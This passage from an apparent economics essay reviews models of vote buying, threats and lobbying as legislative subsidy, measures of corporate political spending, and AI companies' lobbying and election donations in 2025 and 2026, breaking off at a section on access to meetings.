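A lower cap on contributions weakens the threat, so candidates support the group less. Extra support is then worth more to the group, which may start paying for it. Suppose the stronger candidate has a 75 percent chance of winning, so that a dollar given returns half of θ, the value to the group of another unit of support. With a cap of $20,000, the threat alone might win so much support that θ is only $1.50. A dollar given would then return 75 cents, so the group would give nothing. If the cap falls to $10,000, the threat wins half as much support, and θ might rise to $3. A dollar given would then return $1.50, so the group would start to give.

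The group has less influence after the reform than before, but its donations have risen from zero, so anyone following the spending records would think the reform had failed. By the same reasoning, *Citizens United* and the rulings that followed it should have increased the influence of interest groups, because they removed the limit on what a group could threaten to spend. Chamon and Kaplan say that visible spending could then rise or fall, since large groups might spend less because the threat is enough, while smaller ones might spend more. Outside spending has risen enormously, which the model allows but did not predict.

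### Paying only for the decisive vote

A group trying to influence a whole committee may need to spend even less. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at no cost.

His example, in a 2004 version of the paper, is a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000 and needs two votes out of three. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then faces these outcomes:

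| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | nothing | gain of 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | nothing | gain of 1 cent, as the $10,000 payment covers the loss |
| Both yes | loss of $10,000 | loss of $10,000, less 1 cent |

Each neighbour is always a penny better off voting yes, so all three do. But with three yes votes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer owes nobody the $10,000. The developer pays three cents for a sale that costs the neighbours $30,000. The sale would go through even if it were worth only $1,000 to the developer. Talking beforehand does not help the neighbours unless they can bind each other to vote no, because each would still gain a penny by breaking the agreement.

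The same trick works on a committee of any size that does not require a unanimous vote. The buyer can make the offer to every member or to just one more than a majority, so a lopsided vote does not prove that a policy had broad support.

Dal Bó then considers what would raise the price. If the developer can offer only a flat payment for a yes vote, it must fully compensate two neighbours, at $20,000. If the committee requires unanimity, it must compensate all three. In a legislature, members may also suffer personally for a bad vote, such as through a lower chance of re-election. If this loss is worth $2,000 to each of the three, the buyer must spend $6,000 to cover it, still only a fifth of the harm. Political parties can also raise the price by punishing members who break ranks.

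Lobbyists are unlikely to make Dal Bó's exact offer, which is complicated and, as a bribe, illegal, but cruder versions are easier to imagine. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who bribed jurors and apparently tried to convince them that he had already bought the others. A juror who believes this has little reason to hold out for a large bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) show that when committee members' preferences are uncertain, a vote buyer can also exploit how that uncertainty affects each member's chance of being decisive.

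Legislators may sell their votes cheaply even without a special offer. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, assume that voters punish a whole party or legislature for an unpopular law. A legislator who expects the law to pass will suffer whichever way they vote, so may as well take a tiny bribe. If everyone expects it to fail, each will refuse any bribe too small to make up for the personal harm of having backed it. Both outcomes are stable unless the lobbyist can afford to compensate enough members for that harm to pass the law, in which case only the cheap sale is stable. Rasmusen and Ramseyer predict smaller bribes in larger legislatures and larger bribes where voters are better informed. They also point out that honesty cannot explain low prices, since scruples would make votes scarcer and therefore more expensive.

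### Competition among legislators and the missing buyers

Legislators can also undercut each other. A committee chair who needs one more vote to pass a spending bill may have two colleagues to choose from. Whoever is left out gets nothing, so each will settle for very little, and the chair can keep most of the benefits for favoured industries. *Lobbying and Legislative Bargaining* (Helpman and Persson, 1998) combines lobbying with bargaining among legislators. In its model of a system like that of the United States, policy strongly favours whoever sets the agenda, and contributions are very small even though lobbying has a marked effect on policy. In parliamentary systems, the benefits go to the governing coalition instead. Chamon and Kaplan object that such models typically predict no contributions to most candidates, including safe winners, who in fact receive plenty.

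If the returns were this high, every large company should be drawn in. Ansolabehere also raises this objection, and it is a serious problem for the threat model. A company could threaten every member of Congress at almost no cost by setting up a PAC and leaving $10,000 in its account, yet many of the largest companies never set one up.

Dal Bó accepts that a buyer can no longer get control for free once a second buyer is bidding, but says that free control can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. Presumably a newcomer who expects to bid against an established group doesn't expect to gain enough to cover that cost. This explains why a second firm might not fight the sugar industry over sugar, but not why a firm with its own uncontested request stays away, unless a trade association already makes the request on its behalf.

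Rival interest groups would also weaken threats, but Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one group. If soft-drink makers, who want cheap sugar, could promise to replace whatever a politician lost by defying the sugar growers, the growers would have to spend a lot. Threats should therefore work best on issues where one side is organised and the other is not.

### Influence without a bargain

A politician may try to please a company without receiving any offer or threat. *Influence without Bribes* (Fox and Rothenberg 2011) models campaign giving when donors and politicians cannot make deals. In that setting, a company gives to whichever candidate it expects to treat it better. An incumbent who knows this has a reason to treat the company well before it donates.

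The company's threat is credible because funding the friendlier candidate is already in its interest, so it doesn't need to punish anyone for the sake of its reputation. Its influence is also hard to detect, because there is no bargain for a prosecutor to find, and a true ally votes the same way as a nervous politician imitating one. Comparing their votes would therefore suggest that money made no difference.

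A firm can also reward legislators by investing in their districts. In a model by the economist Matthias Dahm, a firm hints that it is more likely to invest in districts whose representatives support its policy. Each legislator wants the investment and might not be able to change the outcome alone, so they all support the policy, even though they would be better off if they had all opposed it. The hint is credible because votes can reveal which districts would welcome the firm, and it would rather invest in those.

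### Help for allies

All these models assume that companies change how politicians behave by rewarding or frightening them. But lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, whose votes they have little need to buy. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists are usually helping their allies rather than trying to change anyone's mind. They give these allies free labour, policy research and political intelligence, such as counts of how colleagues intend to vote.

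The theory assumes that legislators' offices are short of time. Suppose an office has 100 hours of work to give a week and spends 10 percent of them on clean air. If a lobbyist does 20 hours of work that the staff would have done anyway, the office in effect has 120 hours. It will then spend 12 hours on clean air, only two more than before, and the other 18 extra hours will go to other issues. The same help would add ten hours if it went to a stronger ally, who spends half their time on clean air. Lobbyists should therefore concentrate on their strongest allies, and on those with the most power, such as committee leaders.

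Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because the lobbyist's help is useful only if the office puts in time too. A lobbyist might offer to draft an amendment if a staff member also works on it. If each staff hour on clean air brings a free hour from the lobbyist, the first office can keep spending ten hours and get 20 hours of work done, so the lobbyist's ten hours add ten hours of work on clean air.

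In this theory a company's influence depends more on expertise than on cash. This helps explain why think tanks and campaign groups with no money for elections still get meetings, and why the typical PAC gift is well under $1,000. Hall and Deardorff suggest that a small gift may simply confirm that the donor and the politician are on the same side, or get a phone call returned. They expect lobbyists to target wavering legislators only when a public vote is coming, the result is in doubt and the legislator has no strong view.

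The theory also implies limits on what money can do, because a lobbyist cannot subsidise an opponent into agreement and an ally's office can absorb only so much help. That may be one reason companies don't spend more. Even so, the help can matter a great deal on details that few legislators have time to study. Business groups can afford to give much more of it than others can, so legislators work harder on business's concerns without doing anything they consider improper. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can undermine equal representation even when every representative is honest.

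### Telling the models apart

Records of contributions and votes are a poor way to choose between these models and the ones in which money achieves little. Ansolabehere and colleagues found little relationship between contributions and votes after allowing for differences among legislators and their constituents. One would expect that result if money were useless, but also if every legislator faced the same threat or if lobbyists helped only their allies. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, add that the value of access to one legislator depends on the views and procedural powers of all the others, so studying donors and recipients in pairs can mislead.

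A better test is to find a change in how much a group can spend, then see whether policy moves in places where the group spent nothing. *Citizens United* made such a change by overriding bans on corporate election spending that only some states had. If the threat of spending matters, legislators in those states should have become friendlier to companies, even where no company spent anything against them. If money achieves little, they should have voted as before. If a new contribution limit led donations to rise while policy moved against the donors, that result would be even more distinctive.

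Another test is how politicians respond when a group spends heavily to defeat one of their colleagues. If the threat of spending influences them, those in similar seats should move towards the group's position even if it spends nothing on their races. But they might move only because the defeat taught them what voters think, so the evidence is stronger if the attack advertisements never mentioned the group's issue.

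Politicians who are about to leave office should be harder to threaten. Shelef, in *Relational Influence Buying*, models donors and politicians who trade favours over many years. He finds that politicians with less time left raise less money, judging by the ages of members of Congress and by term limits in state legislatures. That fits the idea that donors pay for a long relationship, but politicians who will not run again also have less reason to ask for money. Their votes would be more informative than their fundraising. If a legislator votes with an industry less often after announcing their retirement, fear of its money was probably part of what kept them loyal.

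In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbying mostly changes how hard legislators work rather than how they vote, so the theory needs a different test. If it is right, the allies of a group that lost its lobbyists would keep voting as before but offer fewer amendments and make fewer speeches on the group's issue.

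## Spending records: how much companies in general, and AI firms in particular, put into politics

Tullock's puzzle depends on an accurate count of political spending. The usual count may overstate how active business is in politics, because it includes donations from millions of people who want nothing for themselves. It may also understate that activity, because it leaves out much of what companies do to win influence.

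### Giving as consumption

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most political giving is a form of consumption, much like supporting public radio, rather than an attempt to buy something from politicians. Most of the money in the 2000 elections came from individuals, whose average gift of $115 was too small for anyone to expect a subsidy in return. People give because they believe in a cause, find an election exciting, or were asked by a friend.

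Executives' donations are a useful test of whether political giving depends on income or on the value of government favours, because their companies have more at stake than most donors do. Ansolabehere and colleagues looked at 94 top executives of 12 large companies, including Boeing, Pfizer and Wal-Mart, in the 1998 election cycle. On average, each gave $7,500, or about 0.05 percent of their pay, including $3,000 to the company's PAC. The country as a whole put almost the same share of national income, about 0.04 percent, into the 2000 campaigns.

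Campaign spending has also kept pace with national income. It roughly doubled in real terms between 1976 and 2000, but its share of national income showed no trend. Presidential campaigns took about three times as large a share in the 1880s and 1890s as they did later, and the share stayed roughly level from 1912. Ansolabehere and colleagues admit that either national income or federal spending could explain the growth in campaign spending, because the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.98.

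Elections for state governor offer a better test, because income and government spending move together less closely within states. Ansolabehere and colleagues collected 326 observations from 1976 to 2000 and compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in state election law. Leaving out the terms for population, incumbency and the closeness of the races, their estimate is

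log(campaign spending) = 1.17 × log(income) − 0.09 × log(state government spending)

with all three measured per person. A 10 percent rise in income therefore goes with a rise of about 12 percent in campaign spending, while a 10 percent rise in state spending goes with a fall of about 1 percent. The second effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

The estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.32, so the true coefficient could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.5. At the upper end, campaign spending would rise by about 40 percent if a state doubled its government spending. Income and state spending had a correlation of 0.86 even within states, which makes their effects hard to separate. A budget is also a poor measure of what companies have at stake, since a regulation can cost an industry billions without appearing in the budget. So the test gives good evidence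 that income matters, but only weak evidence that government favours do not.

Ansolabehere and colleagues find it reassuring that candidates can raise money from small donors, because a politician who can do that has little reason to give a PAC what it wants. PACs supplied 46 percent of candidates' money in safe House seats but only 31 percent in the closest races. Candidates who needed more money raised it mainly from individuals giving less than $500.

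That was before super PACs. Semblen's tally shows that 25 people supplied over $1 billion of the outside spending in 2026. A candidate facing a $10 million super PAC campaign would need about 87,000 donations of $115 to match it. The 25 donors may also have been giving for personal satisfaction, but their spending is just as much of a threat to a politician they oppose.

The consumption account doesn't explain lobbying either. Interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what PACs contributed, and companies do not hire lobbyists as a form of consumption. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that business PACs usually behave like investors too. Their account therefore explains most of the money in election campaigns but not most corporate political spending.

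### The political footprint

Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, try to count what campaign records leave out. They imagine a member of Congress meeting a large company's representative and ask what gives the company influence in that meeting. Their measure, the *political footprint*, is the sum of five components.

| Component | How Bombardini and Trebbi value it |
|---|---|
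| Campaign contributions | Gifts from the company's PAC, its employees and the company itself |
| Lobbying | Spending in federal lobbying reports |
| Political charity | 14.3 percent of the grants made by the company's foundation |
| Employees' votes | $145.60 for each employee in the United States |
| Political connections | Recent moves by executives from federal agencies to the company, valued by the extra government contracts that such moves bring |

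The figure of $145.60 per vote comes from their own earlier study of how companies bargain with politicians. Companies with many workers in a district give its representative less money, and the study uses the size of that difference to estimate how much a vote is worth to a politician. Wal-Mart, for example, gives little to members of Congress from its home state of Arkansas, who will listen to the company anyway because so many of their voters depend on it. By this method, the votes of a company's 100,000 American employees are worth $14.6 million.

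Bombardini and Trebbi calculated the footprint for 716 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at some point since 2000. They averaged the figures for 2015 and 2016. The mean footprint was $7 million a year, well above the median of $2.6 million, because a few companies had very large ones. The footprint averaged about 0.05 percent of revenue. Employees' votes were the largest component, followed by lobbying, charity and connections. Campaign contributions, the money Tullock wrote about, came last.

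Whether 0.05 percent is a lot depends on the comparison. These companies typically spend 5 to 10 percent of revenue on research, and a similar share on marketing. Bombardini and Trebbi prefer to compare the footprint with chief executives' pay, which had a median of $9.9 million, since few people would call that trivial. But the footprints of all 716 companies total only about $5 billion a year, while the federal government was spending nearly $4 trillion. The fuller count narrows Tullock's gap but leaves most of it.

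The sum also mixes what companies pay with what they get. It includes $145.60 for each employee's vote, which no company pays, and the value of connections, measured by the contracts they bring in. This makes sense as a measure of power but is misleading as a measure of spending, because counting part of the benefit as a cost narrows the gap between the two without explaining it.

### Charity, executives and unregistered lobbyists

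The charity component rests largely on *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by Marianne Bertrand, Bombardini, Trebbi and the economist Raymond Fisman. The four used tax returns to match each grant from a company's foundation to a congressional district, and lobbying reports to work out which committees of Congress mattered to each company. When a district's representative joined one of those committees, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the district. The comparison follows the same company and the same district over time, so a company's habit of supporting charities near its offices cannot explain the increase.

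One study estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charity had a political motive. American companies gave $36.55 billion to charity in 2023, so the political part would be about $2.3 billion. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that companies' direct gifts, which they need not disclose, follow the same pattern as their foundations' grants. By comparison, PACs of all kinds typically give around $500 million over two years.

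A second study, by the same four economists and Brad Hackinen, looked at non-profits that comment on proposed federal regulations. After a grant from a company's foundation, a non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the company also commented on, and the two comments tended to use similar language. A homeless shelter in Louisiana, for example, commented on AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile after receiving money from AT&T's foundation. Company foundations gave 8 percent of their grants to non-profits that commented on the same rules as the company did. Bombardini and Trebbi add this 8 percent to the 6.3 percent to get 14.3 percent. That total may be too high, because some grants could be counted twice and some of the non-profits would have received money anyway.

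These findings weaken one argument for the consumption account. Ansolabehere and colleagues pointed out that 15 large companies gave $1.6 billion to charity in 1998 and only $16 million to political campaigns, which they took as a sign that companies treat politics as a minor form of charity. But if 6.3 percent of the charity was political, that part was worth about $100 million, six times the campaign money, so companies may have been using charity to gain political influence.

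Executives' donations are also partly strategic. The economist Edoardo Teso found that company directors and executives make 19 percent of all federal campaign donations, and give 11 percent more to members of Congress who join a committee relevant to their company. Someone giving purely for enjoyment would have no reason to do this. But the increase is modest, so many of these donations probably reflect personal politics. Bombardini and Trebbi count all donations by employees towards the company's footprint, which surely exaggerates the employee component.

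Official reports probably understate spending on lobbying. People need not register as lobbyists if they spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying, or if they plan campaigns without contacting officials themselves. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic senator, joined the firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser in 2005 but did not register until 2016. In LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a compilation of official filings, the number of people named as lobbyists falls from 17,043 in 2007 to 11,719 in 2016, while reported spending rises from $3.0 billion to $3.3 billion. Bombardini and Trebbi think the number fell mostly because people avoided registering. They could not estimate how much lobbying goes unreported, so they used the official figures.

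The footprint leaves out several other channels completely:

- **Dark money.** Some of these groups may spend up to half their budget on politics and pass the rest to a similar group, which can do the same. The first group spends 50 cents of each dollar on politics, the second 25 cents, the third 12.5 cents, and so on, until almost the whole dollar has gone to politics.
- **Public campaigns.** In 2012 most Michigan voters supported a ballot measure requiring more renewable energy. Two months later, after a campaign funded largely by two utilities, they rejected it by 62 percent to 38.
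- **Fake public support.** The energy company Entergy paid $55,000 through consultants for actors to speak in favour of a power plant at council meetings in New Orleans. It got its approval, and later a $5 million fine.
- **Trade associations.** The footprint uses each company's own lobbying reports, so it misses what companies pay associations to do. The US Chamber of Commerce has reported more lobbying than any other organisation in LegiList's records, over $1.4 billion since 2007.
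- **Threats.** Bombardini and Trebbi point out that they can measure only money that companies spend, not money that politicians fear they might spend.

### What AI firms spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta, which develops AI but earns most of its money from social media, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

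In the first half of 2026, the two AI labs still spent less than the older technology companies, but they were catching up.

| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.1 million | Largest technology spender in both quarters |
| Google | about $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million | Up from $1.3 million a year earlier |
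| OpenAI | $2.2 million | Up from $1.2 million a year earlier |

The figures for Google, Microsoft and the two labs come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta's come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*. The labs' totals for 2025 combine the figures for the first two quarters in Axios (2025) and exclude $150,000 spent by OpenAI's non-profit arm.

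POGO's total may be somewhat high. It was 23 percent above the second quarter's total, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic reported $3.17 million between them that quarter, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent just under $2 million that quarter, more than Nvidia did. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice.

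Spending has risen most at companies in conflict with the government. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 to $4.9 million in a year, while a ban on selling its most advanced chips to China was costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales. Nvidia therefore had about $10,000 in sales at stake for each dollar it spent on lobbying, the same ratio as for defence contractors in 2000. Both ratios exaggerate the gap between the money at stake and the money spent, because they count sales rather than profits.

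Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year before. The company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its AI, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. This fits the models of political spending in which companies spend more when more is at stake. But Anthropic was also growing very quickly, so its income and its stakes rose together. The same problem weakened the test on governors' races. Much of this lobbying was also defensive, and a company trying to avoid a loss is not necessarily seeking a rent.

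Nobody can say exactly how much of the money goes to AI policy, because companies do not have to break down their lobbying spending by issue. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also worked on child safety, privacy and energy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, and many of them worked for hospitals, banks or universities rather than AI companies.

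Still, the best-known AI companies have a large presence in Washington. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). But even by POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the $4.33 billion in federal lobbying spending reported so far in 2026.

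### Donations to political groups

AI companies and the people who run and fund them have given far more to election groups than they have spent on lobbying. In 2000, interest groups mostly spent more on lobbying than on elections. The largest AI industry donations have come from companies, investors, and individual executives or directors.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Recipient's stated aim |
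|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million in 2026 | Safeguards on AI, and no override of state AI laws unless stronger federal rules replace them |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million promised at its launch in August 2025 | One national set of AI rules in place of differing state laws |
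| Meta | Its own super PACs for state elections | Tens of millions of dollars promised in 2025 | Electing state politicians who support the American technology industry |
| Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI | America PAC and others | About $288 million in the 2024 elections | Electing Donald Trump and other Republicans |
| Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director, and his wife Patty Quillen | Democratic candidates and groups | More than $20 million in recent years | Electing Democrats |

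The figures for Anthropic and Hastings are from Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, and the figure for Musk is from Bombardini and Trebbi. Public First Action is a non-profit that funds super PACs, though Earle calls it a super PAC.

These sums can't be added to get a total for the industry, because some are pledges rather than payments, they cover different years, and some groups give money to others. For example, Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate, so adding the two groups' budgets would count that money twice.

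Personal donations are particularly hard to classify. Musk also runs a car company and a rocket company, and has strong political views. Hastings made his fortune at Netflix, and his donations may have nothing to do with AI. Under Bombardini and Trebbi's approach, such gifts would count towards a company's footprint, while Ansolabehere and colleagues would call most of them consumption. Whichever rule analysts choose, they should apply it equally to Musk, Brockman and Hastings.

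Lobbying records alone are therefore a very incomplete measure of political spending. Anthropic's $40 million in donations is about 11 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. The donations support more regulation, which contradicts a claim by the head of an AI safety campaign group, Brendan Steinhauser, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Stated aims don't prove motives, though. Some members of Congress told Earle they suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back its competitors. Companies that want one national standard could also gain if that standard were weak. Either policy might create a rent for its supporters, benefit the public, or both.

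### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Published revenue figures allow a rough comparison with lobbying spending for three of the companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its lobbying spending for that quarter is not available separately, so the table uses the second quarter's figure.

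| Company | Lobbying | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $2 million (second quarter of 2026) | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.012% |
| Meta | about $25 million a year (2026 rate) | about $201 billion (2025) | 0.013% |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million (2025) | about $216 billion (year to January 2026) | 0.002% |

These shares are much lower than the 0.05 percent average in Bombardini and Trebbi's study, but they cover only lobbying, one of the footprint's five components, so they don't show that AI firms are less active in politics than other companies. Anthropic's revenue over a year would be $68 billion at the third quarter's rate, and its $40 million in donations alone is about 0.06 percent of that, already above that average.

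The footprint also tends to be larger for companies with more employees, because employees' votes are its largest component. By Bombardini and Trebbi's method, the votes of an AI lab's 5,000 American employees would be worth only $728,000, whatever the lab's revenue. But the lab's influence may have little to do with how many people it employs.

Comparing political spending with revenue may be misleading for a company growing this quickly. If its revenue triples while its lobbying doubles, lobbying falls as a share of revenue even though the company is lobbying more. The rules AI firms care about will also affect their future profits. It would be better to compare their political spending with what those rules are worth to them, but that is much harder to measure.

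### What AI firms' filings leave out

Federal lobbying reports do not cover lobbying in the states, where much of the fight over AI regulation has taken place. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several large technology companies had increased their lobbying on AI in New York since 2023. Anthropic registered there for the first time in July 2025. Each state keeps its own records under its own rules, so a national total is hard to compile.

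Trade associations spend money on their members' behalf. Axios reports that the Data Center Coalition's federal lobbying spending rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) included associations in its count of 11 technology and AI companies, which spent $20 million on lobbying in that quarter.

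The reports include lobbyists' pay, but not the value of their connections. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed three new lobbyists who had worked in government. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Anthropic also pays outside firms aligned with both parties, and has paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two founded by Republican lobbyists. OpenAI and Meta have put former White House officials, Chris Lehane and Joel Kaplan respectively, in charge of policy. Bombardini and Trebbi's measure would probably miss most of these hires, because it counts only top executives who recently came from federal agencies.

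Chief executives can lobby a great deal without registering, because lobbying rarely takes up a fifth of their time. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang met President Trump several times in 2025. Those meetings may have mattered more than anything Nvidia's $4.9 million paid for, but they cost the company almost nothing.

AI companies also fund research, some of it on questions that regulators care about. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing power and other support for 15 universities and research institutions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have supported a fund for AI safety research since 2023. Neither programme is evidence of a political motive. To find such evidence, researchers would need to repeat Bertrand and colleagues' test and see whether recipients become more likely to side with their funders in comments on AI regulation.

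Companies may also give unlimited amounts to the committee that pays for a president's inauguration. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million for Trump's 2025 inauguration, and so did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from his own money. The committee must name its donors, but the gifts do not count as lobbying. The election was already over, so the donors were presumably hoping for the new administration's goodwill.

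## Do contributions change votes or open doors?

Most research on whether political money works has looked at votes in Congress, because they are public and easy to count. If contributions buy policy, legislators who receive more from an industry should vote its way more often than similar legislators who receive less. The evidence for this is weak. But a company can also get what it wants before any vote, by getting a meeting or supplying the wording of a bill, and the evidence that contributions help with this is stronger.

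### The survey of voting studies

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress, on subjects from the minimum wage to nuclear missiles. A typical article estimated how votes varied with contributions, controlling for factors such as the legislator's party or ideology. In three-quarters of the estimates, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or larger contributions were associated with less support for the donor's position.

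The working paper by Ansolabehere and colleagues reports that one in four studies found that contributions buy votes, but that figure is a share of estimates, and some studies made far more estimates than others. Their published table gives full counts for 34 studies, which made 472 estimates. Of these estimates, 124 (26 percent) were significant and had the expected sign. Four studies made more than half of the estimates, and only 13 percent of the estimates in those four were significant, compared with 41 percent in the other 30. In 18 of the 34 studies, at least half of the estimates were significant.

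Even 26 percent is far more than chance would produce. If contributions had no connection with votes, about 2.5 percent of estimates should be statistically significant with the expected sign. Some of the excess may arise because journals prefer positive results or because researchers pick bills where money seemed to matter. Contributions and votes are still probably correlated on some issues, but that doesn't establish whether the money causes the votes.

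Ansolabehere and colleagues name two problems with assuming that contributions change votes. The first is that donors give to legislators who already agree with them. An oil company will support a legislator from an oil-producing district who would vote for drilling anyway, and unless researchers can measure everything that makes the legislator favor the industry, they will attribute the vote to the money. The second is that some contributions are rewards for votes already cast.

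Both problems can make money look more powerful than it is, but donors' choices can also hide a real effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that this happens if donors give to waverers instead of safe supporters. Suppose safe supporters vote with an industry 90 percent of the time without receiving anything, and contributions raise waverers' support from 50 to 70 percent. A researcher comparing the two groups would find less support among legislators who received money, even though it had raised their support by 20 points.

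### Comparing legislators with themselves

Ansolabehere and colleagues then ran their own test, using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce. In each two-year Congress, the Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills that matter to business and scores every member from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. The test covered about 3,400 scores for House members from 1978 to 1994. In simplified form, it estimated

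score = b × corporate contributions + c × labour contributions + other influences

with three different sets of other influences. The table converts the results into points on the Chamber's scale.

| Other influences allowed for | Extra $60,000 from corporate PACs | Extra $50,000 from labour PACs | Republican instead of Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, region and the district's voting habits | +1.9 | −5.7 | +32.6 |
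| Party and everything lasting about the district | +0.4 | −2.2 | +40.6 |
| Everything lasting about the individual legislator | +0.1 | −0.7 | not applicable |

Even in the first row, an extra $60,000 of corporate money, a large difference at the time, changed less than half a vote per Congress. Labour money changed about one vote. The effect of corporate money disappears in the last row, which tests whether the same legislator voted with the Chamber more often after receiving more of it.

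Because donors may give to legislators based on how they vote, Ansolabehere and colleagues repeated the test with *instrumental variables*. They replaced each legislator's contributions with an estimate based on facts such as a close race or a seat on a powerful committee, which affect how much a legislator raises but supposedly don't affect how they vote. An extra $60,000 of corporate money then appeared to lower the score by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The assumption is doubtful, since a close race may itself make a legislator vote more cautiously. But scores from five other groups, including the main union federation and an environmental group, gave similar results.

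This is good evidence that contributions did not buy votes on the big business issues of the day, but money is unlikely to have much influence on those issues. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) cites the political scientist Mark Smith's finding that the Chamber largely failed to get what it wanted. The Chamber can take a strong position only on matters that unite its members, such as labour law, and these also unite unions and consumer groups against it. By contrast, a company that wants one clause in a tax bill may face no organised opposition.

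Two earlier studies that also compared legislators with themselves disagreed in a way that fits this distinction. Bronars and Lott looked at 35 votes on various subjects and found significant effects in 5 of 50 estimates. Stratmann, who also made the sugar estimate, looked at two banking votes and found significant effects in all six estimates.

### What happens before a vote

Companies can influence a bill before Congress votes on it by helping to write it. Daniel Kildee, a member of Congress from Michigan, voted for a bill in the House Financial Services Committee without knowing that the bank Citigroup had drafted much of it, according to WAMC's *When lobbyists literally write the bill* (2013). He later voted against it on the House floor. A study of floor votes would count him as a legislator whom Citigroup had failed to influence, and would miss the bank's role in drafting the bill.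 Citigroup maintained that its proposals were good for the whole financial system.

Money can also affect how hard a politician works on a bill. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted the right way but "did not twist arms", because he hoped to raise money from high-tech companies on the other side. The lobbyist may have misjudged the ally's motives, but if the story is true, the prospect of donations kept the ally from leading the campaign, even though it didn't change his vote.

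Other evidence suggests that outside groups matter most at the start of the legislative process. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the letters that members of Congress send each other to win support for bills. Endorsements from well-connected groups helped a bill gain cosponsors early on, but had less direct influence as the bill moved towards passage.

Studies of votes in Congress also leave out decisions by government agencies. One of the few early studies of these decisions supports the view that money buys little. Hansen and Park found that an industry's PAC contributions typically had no effect on its chances of winning a favourable decision from the International Trade Administration, a federal agency that rules on complaints about unfairly cheap or subsidised imports.

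Voting studies also miss threats to spend money. Kalla and Broockman compare this mistake to concluding that guns matter little in robbery because robbers seldom fire them.

### Who gets a meeting

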